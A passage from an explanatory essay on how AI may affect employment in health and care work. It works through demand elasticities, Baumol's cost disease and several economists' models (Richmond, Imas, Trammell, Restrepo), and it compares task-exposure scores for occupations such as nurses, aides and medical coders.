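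Employment in an occupation can also fall while the remaining workers' pay rises relative to other workers'. Silicon Continent reports that employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Online booking replaced the simple work, and the agents who stayed moved into selling expensive, customised trips. Some of the increase may have occurred only because the worst-paid agents left.

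Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows in a model that keeping a bundle of tasks together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a rule requiring doctors to approve every billing code would keep a doctor involved but would not protect the coder whose work the software had taken over.

### When cheaper services create jobs

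Suppose an agency employs 100 home health aides and each becomes 10% more productive. A visit now needs 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the labour it needed before. If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price also falls to about 91% of its old level.

The number of aides the agency needs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. The elasticity for home health aides in Richmond's framework is −0.8. The minus sign, omitted from here on, means that people buy more when the price falls. At 0.8, families buy about 7.9% more visits, and the agency needs 100 × 1.079 ÷ 1.1, or about 98 aides. In general, employment is multiplied by 1.1 to the power (elasticity − 1), so an elasticity of 1.5 raises it by about 5% and an elasticity of 1 leaves it unchanged.

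A 2% loss would mean about 82,000 fewer of the 4.35 million American jobs for home health and personal care aides. If productivity doubled, the same formula would give a loss of 13%. Language models are unlikely to cause either loss soon, because they can save aides time on records but can't speed up physical tasks such as bathing someone.

Wages are usually only part of the price. A clinic also pays for rent, equipment, insurance and software, and a nurse working faster doesn't make these cheaper. The table shows how employment changes after the same 10% rise in productivity if pay and all other costs per visit stay constant. Its last column uses 22.5%, the infusion nurses' original share of the hypothetical clinic's income.

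| Price elasticity | Wages are the whole price | Wages are half the price | Wages are 22.5% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.9% | −5.6% | −7.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −4.8% | −7.2% |
| 1.5 | +4.9% | −2.5% | −6.2% |
| Elasticity needed to keep all the jobs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

When wages are half the price, the price falls by only about 4.5%, and even an elasticity of 1.5 isn't enough to prevent any job losses. If the employer kept the whole saving, the price wouldn't fall and employment would drop by 9%, whatever the elasticity. Richmond acknowledges in the European framework that the data do not show how much of a productivity gain reaches buyers as lower prices.

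Demand for care depends on more than price. Some clinics have waiting lists, and faster or better care may also attract people. Richmond tries to account for such changes when estimating employment effects. People may also buy more care because they have become richer, which economists measure separately as income elasticity. The table leaves out all of these factors, so its outlook is probably too pessimistic for clinics with long waiting lists.

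### Weak points in the evidence

A language model generated the elasticities. It is listed as GPT-5.4 in Richmond's main text but as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in the appendix. Richmond instructed the model to keep estimates closer to zero if insurance payments, licensing or public budgets limit demand, so the low figures for care work partly reflect that instruction.

Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with published research but offers limited comparisons. One study estimated an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, about twice the model's figures of 0.3 to 0.45. If the estimate of 0.8 for aides were too low by a similar amount, the true elasticity could be 1.2, and the 2% loss in the simple calculation would become a 2% gain. Richmond lists aides among the occupations with the least elastic demand, yet their estimate of 0.8 is above the median of about 0.7 in the European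 framework.

Richmond treats ChatGPT use as support for the classification because people use it about three times as much in the jobs at higher automation risk as in those with less immediate change. But exposure differs between the two groups by about as much, so it could explain the difference in use.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Exposure seen in ChatGPT use | Use as a share of exposure |
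|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Reorganised | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Growing with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

The share in the last column is only four percentage points lower for reorganised jobs than for those at higher risk. The gap should be much larger if human necessity held back the use of AI, so exposure alone explains most of the pattern.

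Unemployment hasn't followed the categories either. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 0.6 percentage points, from 4.5% to 5.1%, among people in the jobs that Richmond expected to change least. It rose by 0.3 points in each of the other three groups, including both the one expected to grow and the one at risk. The framework could still be right, because unemployment depends on much besides AI, and OpenAI notes that the effects may appear first in hiring and entry-level jobs. Richmond also assigned unemployed people to a group by their last job, which leaves out graduates who have never had one.

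OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company after complaining that its research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Richmond did publish the awkward unemployment figures and a long list of caveats. Even so, economists who don't work for an AI developer need to check the labels and elasticities. This excludes Imas, who works at Google DeepMind.

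Even correct labels could go out of date. Richmond limits the framework to the near term partly because better robots could weaken physical necessity and changing preferences could weaken relational necessity. Autor and Thompson point to chess and Go, where teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved enough that the people added nothing. If the same happened in diagnosis, a doctor who checks the software's conclusions would keep that role only as long as the law or the patient required it.

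## The view that people will pay for a human being

Patients may still want a doctor in the room after software can work without one. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas bases a forecast on such preferences. He supposes that machines will be able to copy most of what people produce, which he calls "a big if", and argues that people would still be scarce wherever buyers care that a person was involved.

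Imas argues that automation makes commodities, meaning goods whose value doesn't depend on who made them, cheap enough to raise people's real incomes. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards services. In some of those services, buyers are paying partly for the human being, so a firm that automated them would remove part of what it sells. These services make up the relational sector, where Imas places nurses and therapists alongside teachers, clergy and bespoke tailors.

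Imas accepts that labour's share of national income may fall. He claims only that the relational sector would remain a substantial part of rich economies, and he is more worried about poor countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones.

### Why richer people buy different things

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat no less. Food has a low income elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when their income rises by 1%. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their budget on goods with an income elasticity above 1.

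*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates elasticities for the average US household of 0.37 for agricultural goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household with 10% more to spend would therefore buy roughly 4% more agricultural goods, 8% more manufactured goods and 12% more services.

Imas relies on another result from Comin and colleagues, that rising incomes explain over 75% of structural change, the movement of workers from one sector to another. They fitted a model to 39 countries since the Second World War. In the model, the ratio of service jobs to manufacturing jobs depends on the relative prices of the two and on how rich people are, so they could calculate how much of the predicted change each factor would produce alone. The figure of over 75% comes from a 2019 revision of their paper. They put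 it at 73% a year later, and wrote only "the bulk" in the summary of the version published in 2021.

The figure is probably somewhat high for Imas's purpose. In the 2020 version, prices alone account for 27% of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services across all 39 countries, but 36% in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Imas is writing about rich countries. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally.

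Even a perfect estimate would support only the third step. "Services" includes banking and software as well as nursing. A household that spent every extra dollar on streaming and automated medical advice would fit the model as well as one that hired a nurse. Imas adds that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He doesn't list medical care among these. Insurers and governments pay for so much of it that household spending is a poor measure of what patients want.

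### Baumol's cost disease

Care can also take up more of people's budgets without any change in what they want. The economist William Baumol explained this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

Suppose a factory worker and a home health aide both earn $20 an hour. In an hour, the worker makes one chair and the aide gives two baths. New machines let the worker make four chairs an hour, and competition between factories pushes the worker's pay up to $80. The care agency has to pay about $80 too, or its aides will leave for the factory. The labour in a chair still costs $20, but the labour in a bath has gone from $10 to $40, although the aide's work hasn't changed. A family that wants as many baths as before must now spend more on them relative to chairs.

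People usually bring up the cost disease to complain about hospital bills or tuition fees. Imas welcomes it because it moves spending and jobs towards work that resists automation. But the aides in the example got their raise because factories were competing for workers. If the factory runs without people, it no longer competes for aides, and former factory workers may apply for the aides' jobs. Aides' pay would then rise only if demand for care grew faster than the number of people looking for care work.

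### Experiments on paying for a person

Baumol's mechanism protects an aide's job only while machines can't give baths. Imas looks to experiments for a reason people would keep the job once they can.

In one experiment, which Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. The researchers told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and varied how many copies existed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas later told Patel that the larger edition had 500 copies and that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% increase.

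Imas has also explained the result in two ways. In the essay, he attributes it to rivalry, the desire for what others can't have. His earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz support this, since bids roughly doubled when people learned that a random group would be barred from buying. In the interview, he said instead that a single print feels like a connection with the artist in a way that a print from an edition of 500 does not.

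The implications for nursing depend on which explanation is right. If rivalry drives the premium, it might help doctors who sell exclusive access to wealthy clients, but not a nurse on an ordinary ward. Few patients would value a nurse more because the patient in the next bed had none. If connection drives it, a nurse who has known a patient for months resembles the single print, while one who reads from a script over the telephone resembles copy number 317. The bidders also weren't ill, and they were spending their own money on an object to keep. The experiment is evidence that some people will pay for human origin, but it doesn't measure how much a patient would pay for a human nurse.

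A larger experiment found no such preference. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, had an AI design others by itself, and asked buyers how much they would pay to play each. The three studies had 1,025 participants. In the first, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers'. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human designers either.

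A one-minute game is very different from a cancer diagnosis, so the result may not apply to health care. The human designers had also used AI to write the code, and Imas and Mandel found that AI involvement makes a work seem less exclusive, so there may have been little human premium left to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann add that buyers might care more about designers they knew. Patients often know their therapist or family doctor.

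Surveys in which patients say they want a human carer can't settle whether they would pay for one, because what people say about AI can differ from how they spend their money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment on short stories with 654 people. Almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story written by AI, according to Stuff (2025), but their actual choices showed no such discount.

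### The doctor who only gives the diagnosis

Imas thinks artists and performers are the wrong comparison, and prefers his example of the doctor who only gives the diagnosis and supports the patient. He told Patel that researchers could use conjoint analysis to find out whether patients would pay more for that visit than for one with no doctor. In conjoint analysis, people choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in one or two features. One version of the visit would be fully automated, and another would leave a single task to a person.

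Suppose an automated visit costs $20, and patients would pay $60 if a doctor explained the diagnosis and stayed for questions. If that takes 15 minutes, the extra $40 can support pay of up to $160 an hour. If patients would pay only $5 extra, that supports up to $20 an hour, which might attract a kind listener but not a physician. The size of the premium therefore determines both whether a person does the job and who that person is. The number of jobs could also fall. If each visit used to take 45 minutes of a doctor's time, including paperwork, one doctor could now see three times as many patients.

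Nobody knows how much more people would actually pay for a human. "We don't have any data," Imas told Patel, referring to consumer demand in general as well as this case. He compared workers with horses, which people replaced because they cared only about moving the load. He accepts that his argument fails if patients likewise care only about getting the right diagnosis, or if people will pay for a human in too few jobs.

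### Cheaper care and richer buyers

Two economists at OpenAI still expect care to provide a lot of work. In August 2026, Richmond, who built the jobs framework, and Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, argued that nurses, aides, teachers and childcare workers could make up a large share of new employment after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

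Richmond and Chatterji argue partly that many people already go without care they want but can't afford, such as help with an ageing parent or regular therapy. They also expect richer people to buy better care rather than more of the same. Few patients want twice as many hospital stays, but many would like longer appointments and a call after they go home. Software might detect that a heart patient has gained weight and hasn't collected a prescription, and a nurse would then ring the patient, talk to the family and arrange a visit.

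Small improvements of this kind can take a lot of people. One estimate is that cutting average class sizes in American schools by a fifth would require about 920,000 more teachers. The source of that estimate gives no comparable figure for nursing.

This seems to conflict with the low elasticities in Richmond's framework, 0.8 for home health aides and 0.7 for childcare workers. But those are price elasticities, which describe what happens over two or three years if care gets cheaper and buyers' incomes stay the same. The case for a larger care economy mostly concerns buyers who have become richer, over a longer period, and care may well become more expensive in that time. The two effects can be combined in a simple formula:

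visits bought = old visits × (income ratio)^(income elasticity) ÷ (price ratio)^(price elasticity)

The table applies it to a home care agency, using the services figure of 1.2 as the income elasticity. The first row is the earlier case, in which the agency passes on the whole saving from faster aides. In the other two rows, a visit takes as much work as before.

| What changes | Aides' jobs if price elasticity is 0.8 | Aides' jobs if price elasticity is 1.5 |
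|---|---|---|
| Aides become 10% more productive | −2% | +5% |
| Buyers become 50% richer | +63% | +63% |
| Buyers become 50% richer and visits cost 50% more | +18% | −11% |

A low price elasticity leads to job losses when care gets cheaper, but it protects jobs when the cost disease makes care more expensive, because families don't cut back much. The framework is therefore compatible with the care-economy argument. However, the gains in the table depend heavily on the income elasticity of 1.2, which is an estimate for all services together. With an income elasticity of 0.7, the 18% gain in the last row would become a 4% loss.

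### Whether new goods will absorb the money

Richer buyers might instead spend their money on things nobody has invented yet. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, had made this argument a few weeks before Imas's essay appeared, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell begins by showing that even a mild taste for human services could, in principle, keep labour's share of income high. One version of the model describes people's satisfaction as

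satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and L is the quantity of goods that people value for their human origin. N is the most satisfaction that the existing kinds of machine-made goods could give, and e is about 2.718. Each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit adds. The number of people is limited, so L stays at 1 in the table while K grows.

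| Machine-made goods (K) | Ceiling on satisfaction from them (N) | Share of spending on human goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

If machines make ten times as many of the same kinds of goods, people get their fill of them, and almost all spending goes to other people. But if inventors also create enough new goods to raise the limit on how much people want from machine-made goods tenfold, the share of spending that goes to other people shrinks to 1%.

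Trammell thinks history looks more like the last row. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and would one day spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because they prefer cars and smartphones to more horses or more songs. AI could also invent new products, which might raise the ceiling faster than before.

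Human services also take up the buyer's time. Trammell points out that even a free concert can be unattractive if something better is on. This could matter for psychotherapy if clients came to prefer an hour with a machine. It matters less for a nurse dressing a wound, since the patient has to spend that time whoever provides the treatment.

In a piece also published by Forethought, Trammell argues that nursing, teaching and haircuts have kept needing so many workers because human hands and minds could do things that no machine could. If that is right, the long growth of nursing supports the view that durable jobs consist of tasks AI cannot do, but it doesn't show that patients will pay for a human once a machine can do the work.

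Imas replies that singers are too narrow a category. Care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also points to today's very rich, who can buy any machine-made product and still spend heavily on handmade clothes and meals that people cook for them. Trammell answers in a comment under the essay that the rich have bought more human service than the poor since the Dark Ages. He thinks using billionaires' spending to predict what ordinary people will buy in a richer future is like using a medieval lord's spending to predict the budget of an American on $40,000 a year.

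Imas and Trammell both cite a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer. It found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, but that the labour share has fallen anyway because new technology gave capital more uses. Imas emphasises the first finding and Trammell the second. Trammell has the stronger argument on the labour share, since the technical model behind Imas's essay leaves out new kinds of goods.

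A falling labour share wouldn't necessarily put nurses out of work, though. Trammell thinks wages may well rise in absolute terms while their share of income shrinks towards zero. A country could then employ more nurses than today, at higher pay, while nearly all its income went to the owners of machines. Nurses' jobs are more at risk from a machine that patients like as much as a human nurse than from any number of new goods.

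### Who could afford the care

People who need care often lack the money to pay for it. Many older people need the most help after their savings have run out and they can no longer earn. Richmond and Chatterji accept that ordinary market demand won't provide enough care or get it to those who need it. They call for more public funding, better pay for aides, and payment rules that reward hospitals for giving patients more time instead of adding appointments. Their proposal is therefore a political programme as well as a forecast.

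Suppose a town has 100 households that each earn $50,000 and buy one hour of home care a week, and AI doubles the town's total income. If the households share the gain equally and the income elasticity is again 1.2, each buys about 2.3 hours a week, or 230 hours in all. If one household gets the whole gain, its income is 101 times what it was, and by the same formula it buys about 254 hours a week. That is enough for one carer day and night and a second for half the time. Nobody has measured an elasticity over such a range, but some very rich families employ staff on this scale.

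The town would then buy 353 hours of care, more than if everyone had shared the gain, so concentrated wealth needn't reduce the number of care jobs. But the other 99 households would still get one hour each, and they would get less if the rich household's demand raised aides' pay or if they had lost their own jobs to AI.

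## The view that human work will remain only where it is not worth automating

An aide could also keep the job even if machines did it better and patients had no preference, provided the machines had something more valuable to do. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models this case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He counts the energy that machines use as part of computing power, so the model covers physical work such as bathing a patient as well as writing a chart.

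### Bottleneck and supplementary work

The model adds together what people and machines do:

work done = human labour + (computing power ÷ computing power that replaces one unit of labour)

In symbols, X = L + Q ÷ α, where each kind of work has its own α. If α is 10 for care, meaning that a machine needs ten units of computing power to do an hour of it, then three hours of an aide's time and 20 units of computing power yield 3 + 20 ÷ 10 = 5 hours of care.

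Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit both stay within limits. He suggests this category includes hospitality, design, literature, customer support, judicial work and perhaps his own job as an academic economist.

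The word "bottleneck" can mislead because Frey and Osborne used it for abilities that machines lacked, while Restrepo uses it for work that machines are certain to take over. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast discussion of Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin disagree about the term. Fradkin recalls that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper wanted another word.

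Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, use an example to explain why machines take over every bottleneck. At first, AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. This split seems to fit Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. The supply of bread grows with computing power, but the supply of wine does not. If wine is a bottleneck, another bottle eventually becomes worth more than the bread the same computing power could make, so AI starts making wine too. If wine is supplementary, its value may never get that high, and people can go on making it by themselves.

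The model shows only that people may keep some supplementary work. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, goes further. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines might never take over much of today's work.

### Why a wage can't stay above the cost of replacement

Suppose a home care agency pays an aide $17 an hour. A machine would need ten units of computing power to provide an hour of the same care, and each unit could otherwise produce $5 worth of drug research. Using the machine would cost $50 an hour in lost research, so the agency is better off with the person.

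If the aide's pay rose to $60, the agency would switch to the machine and save $10 an hour. Other agencies would do the same until aides accepted $50 or left. So, in general,

highest lasting wage = value of one unit of computing power in its other uses × units that replace an hour of the worker's labour

| What changes | Units per hour of care | Value of a unit elsewhere | Highest lasting wage |
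|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| Computing power becomes plentiful | 10 | $1.50 | $15 |
| Better software needs less of it | 3 | $5 | $15 |
| Researchers find better uses for it | 10 | $8 | $80 |

With plenty of people looking for care work, the aide's wage could stay at $17, well below the $80 ceiling. Restrepo explains that employers leave supplementary work to people because a surplus of workers already keeps wages too low to justify using computing power. If richer families competed for aides, pay could rise, but only as far as the ceiling, and Baumol's cost disease could not push it any higher. When the ceiling falls to $15, the aide has to take a pay cut or find work that is harder to replace.

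People therefore end up doing the work that would take the most computing power to automate. If a language model could keep an aide's records using a hundredth of a unit an hour, an hour of record-keeping would be worth 5 cents in the first row of the table, so the aide would spend the whole day on physical care.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post, applies the same reasoning to doctors. In its example, an hour-long appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one, but the same computing power could earn $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to hire the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better.

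Noahpinion and Restrepo disagree about how the value of computing power will change. The blog post predicts that its value in other uses will rise without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model, each added unit of computing power goes to a less valuable use than the last, until the value of another unit falls to a constant level. The ceiling on wages depends on the value of that last unit, so Restrepo's reasoning is sounder if technology stands still.

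In a second version of the model, AI also does science, and new knowledge makes both people and machines more productive. Restrepo's equation for output then implies that wages rise with knowledge. If computing power grew by 10% a year and knowledge by 5%, wages would grow by about 5% and output by about 15%. His conclusion that wages stop growing therefore holds only in the version without scientific progress, but labour's share of income falls in both.

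### Higher pay and a vanishing share

In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the bottleneck work, the contributions of computing power and labour to total income are added together, so more computing power raises total income without raising the value of labour. The table shows a hypothetical country where wages rise by half during the transition and then stay flat.

| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Labour share |
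|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Machines do all the bottleneck work | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Owners' income grows tenfold | 90 | 2,100 | 4% |
| It grows tenfold again | 90 | 21,000 | 0.4% |

Restrepo's argument that average wages won't fall uses a thought experiment. A small group of workers with the same mix of skills as everyone else moves to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as they did before AI. If their wages outside the zone had been lower than the value of what they produce inside it, the move would have raised the country's output. But the model assumes that competition has already arranged work in the most productive way, so no such gain is possible. The argument applies to the average wage, and wages in a particular occupation could still fall.

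It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, which AI companies may want as well. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) bases a forecast on this point. If the amount of land is fixed, increasing both labour and equipment by 1% might raise output by only 0.9%. In that case, if AI multiplies both a thousandfold, wages fall by half unless technology improves. Barnett put the chance of wages too low to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Comparative advantage would still give everyone work, but that work might not pay enough to buy food.

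Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds in a footnote that combined income from labour and land would rise even without that expansion, though an aide who owns no land might not benefit. Benzell also warns that investors may stop buying the equipment that makes people productive if robots bring higher returns. He still gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI arrives, and raised it to 71% after discussing the paper.

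In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI also raises wages while lowering the labour share, but under narrower conditions. Both happen when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can substitute AI for workers, is between 1 and about 3. Above that, AI lowers both wages and the labour share.

A labour share near zero may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. He cites 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run figure for computers, which would make the brains' combined capacity negligible by comparison. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case the labour share would shrink much sooner.

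So in this model a job can last, and even pay as well as before, while the people who do it get almost none of the economic growth. Restrepo sums up supplementary work as "stable employment but no growing wages". The model can't show how many aides there will be, because it assumes that everyone finds work.

The transition could be rough. If a shortage of computing power holds AI back, machines take over an occupation's tasks one at a time, and its wage dips and recovers as workers move to the remaining tasks. If software holds AI back, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when software automates the last task. Lichtenberg compares this to the pay of construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites.

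### Where bedside care, diagnosis and companionship belong

Restrepo puts none of these three on either list, and says that the boundary will depend on what people in the future want. He does discuss therapists and other health workers, whose human touch might seem impossible to copy. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for anything a machine lacks, and asks whether anyone would keep sick children from being treated by a machine because it lacked "the human touch". Under this assumption, the human touch only raises α, the computing power that a machine needs to do the work. The model doesn't cover patients who would refuse a machine no matter what it could do.

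The rest is inference from his definitions. Diagnosis is probably a bottleneck. People tend to pay more to stay alive as they get richer, so if only doctors could diagnose, the price of a diagnosis would keep rising until machines were worth using. Doctors could still diagnose alongside the machines, but each would earn only the value of the computing power their work saved.

Bedside care is harder to classify. A population of fixed size needs only so many baths and dressings, which suggests that the work is supplementary. But if richer patients want more and more hours of attention, and the number of nurses can't keep up, the value of another hour could rise to the ceiling. The growing demand that Imas and the OpenAI economists expect to create care jobs would then lead to automation, unless patients insisted on a person.

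Companionship most resembles hospitality and live performance, which Restrepo thinks people could keep doing. But people will keep supplementary work only where replacing them is expensive, and a language model needs little computing power to hold a conversation. Companies already use AI for customer support, which Restrepo also lists as supplementary. A medical secretary's job could therefore disappear even though the economy would grow without more medical secretaries.

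### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) begin with athletes, whom computing power can't replace because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They don't think this ruins the theory, because growth could continue without limit as long as AI could do enough kinds of work to sustain it, even if other kinds always needed people.

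Restrepo discusses the same example in his slides. He doubts that sport or art could be a bottleneck, since both compete with entertainment made by AI. Even if everyone came to value some art form infinitely, he argues, it would support growing wages only for "a select few". That may be true of football stars, whom millions can watch at once, but a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. A strong enough preference for human nurses would therefore support a great many of them.

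Thompson and colleagues also object to the assumption that doubling labour and computing power doubles what people get out of the economy. As people become richer, they want different things, including more health care. Lashkari found this in the study with Comin and Mestieri that Imas relies on. Raw materials such as rare earths may also run short.

They are less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. His proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, but today's economy is already partly automated, so moving to full automation could still lower wages, particularly if AI takes workers' most expert tasks first. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. This seems the most serious objection for nurses and aides, because the thought experiment about the zone doesn't answer it.

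Computing power may not grow as the model requires, either. Thompson and colleagues report that annual gains in processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, so slower progress in chips alone needn't hold AI back for long.

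Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, respond to Restrepo's title by saying that humans "will indeed be missed". They expect AI's output to grow faster than people's ability to check it, which would make checking the scarce and well-paid work. A hospital could, for example, produce a million treatment plans overnight but have enough doctors to review only a few hundred. Restrepo rules this out with his first assumption, that machines can do every kind of work, including checking. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI system checking another may share its blind spots. If they are right, experienced doctors would stay valuable, but hospitals might train fewer of them once AI did the routine work that junior doctors learn from.

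### Trades too small to automate

Cost can also protect a job from automation, even without AGI or a shortage of computing power. In a small trade, sales of a specialized machine may never cover the cost of developing it. Violin makers, restorers of old buildings and people who repair unusual equipment all have few customers and do physical work that varies from one job to the next.

Suppose a machine costs $200 million to develop and then does the work for half of what a person costs. In a trade with 1,000 workers earning $60,000 each, it would save $30 million a year and take almost seven years to recover its development cost. Home health and personal care aides in the United States together earn about $152 billion a year, calculated at the median wage. A machine that did their work for half the price would recover the same development cost in about a day.

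The size of the market for aides therefore doesn't protect them, because it gives companies an enormous incentive to try to automate their work. Within health care, the argument applies much better to people who make and paint artificial eyes. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate by Maja Svanberg and others that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would still be cheaper for decades at some visual tasks that computers can already do.

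That protection depends on each trade needing its own machine. A general-purpose robot that could learn both to paint artificial eyes and to repair violins would spread its development cost over thousands of trades, and the small ones would lose most of their protection.

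## What language models can do in medicine and care, task by task

Language models already handle text from every trade, and health care produces a lot of it. Researchers have scored each health occupation for exposure to these models, counted how often people ask them health questions, and tested them on notes, diagnosis and advice.

### How exposed the test occupations are

Two sets of scores cover all the test occupations, with medical secretaries and coders scored separately. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* lists the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which estimate how much of a job a language model could greatly speed up. *Working with AI* (2025), by researchers then at Microsoft, bases its scores on what people did with the company's Copilot chatbot over nine months of 2024.

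The Microsoft score is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of a job's activities that people brought to the chatbot, how often the chatbot completed them, and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. For interpreters, who score highest, that is 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.57, or 0.49. The table's last column gives average scores for groups of occupations. The two scales differ, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

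| Test occupation | 2023 score | Microsoft score for the wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 0.69 | 0.24 (all secretaries) |
| Medical coders (medical records specialists) | 0.62 | 0.10 (health technicians) |
| Radiologists | 0.48 | 0.13 (diagnosing and treating practitioners) |
| Primary care physicians | 0.42 (family doctors), 0.45 (general internists) | 0.13 (same group) |
| Psychotherapists | 0.38 (clinical and counselling psychologists), 0.26 (mental health counsellors) | 0.26 (social scientists), 0.25 (counsellors and social workers) |
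| Registered nurses | 0.33 | 0.13 (same group as physicians) |
| Home health aides | 0.07 | 0.04 (with nursing assistants) |

Task scores explain the top and bottom of the 2023 column. O*NET lists 16 tasks for medical secretaries, and their scores total 11 out of 16. Coders score 10.5 out of 17. Almost everything these workers do involves taking in text or speech and producing text. The 15 tasks listed for home health aides total only 1 point, with none for bathing a patient or helping one out of bed. That total means raters thought a language model could greatly speed up either one task by itself or two with extra software.

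The lists are so short that their wording matters a good deal. Personal care aides score 0.23, more than three times as much as home health aides, even though the work is so similar that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the two occupations together. Part of the difference probably comes from how O*NET describes the two jobs.

The indices disagree most about psychotherapists, who score far below secretaries in the 2023 index, while the groups that include them score slightly above secretaries in the Microsoft index. The 2023 raters asked whether a model could halve the time a task takes without any loss of quality, which is hard to imagine for an hour of therapy. The Microsoft researchers counted activities such as advising and explaining, which people often ask chatbots to do. A therapist's exposure therefore depends largely on whether advice from a chatbot counts as the same activity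 as therapy.

Medical coders have a low Microsoft score because it is an average for a group that also includes eye doctors' technicians, who score 0.007. The group's average of 0.10 is therefore a poor guide to coding.

In a hospital, whether a job involves mostly text or bodily care is a better guide to its exposure than whether it is a practitioner or support job. Health practitioners average 0.34 on the 2023 exposure scores and health support workers 0.24, but the support average combines medical transcriptionists, at 0.87, with orderlies, at zero. It also weights every occupation equally, so transcriptionists count as much as home health aides, a far larger occupation. Medical secretaries are in neither group because the government classes them as office workers.

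Mouchel and colleagues' newer scores for health practitioners are well below the 2023 scores. Health practitioners, office workers and protective services had the largest gaps of the broad occupational groups, mainly because the newer raters gave less credit for software that nobody has built yet.

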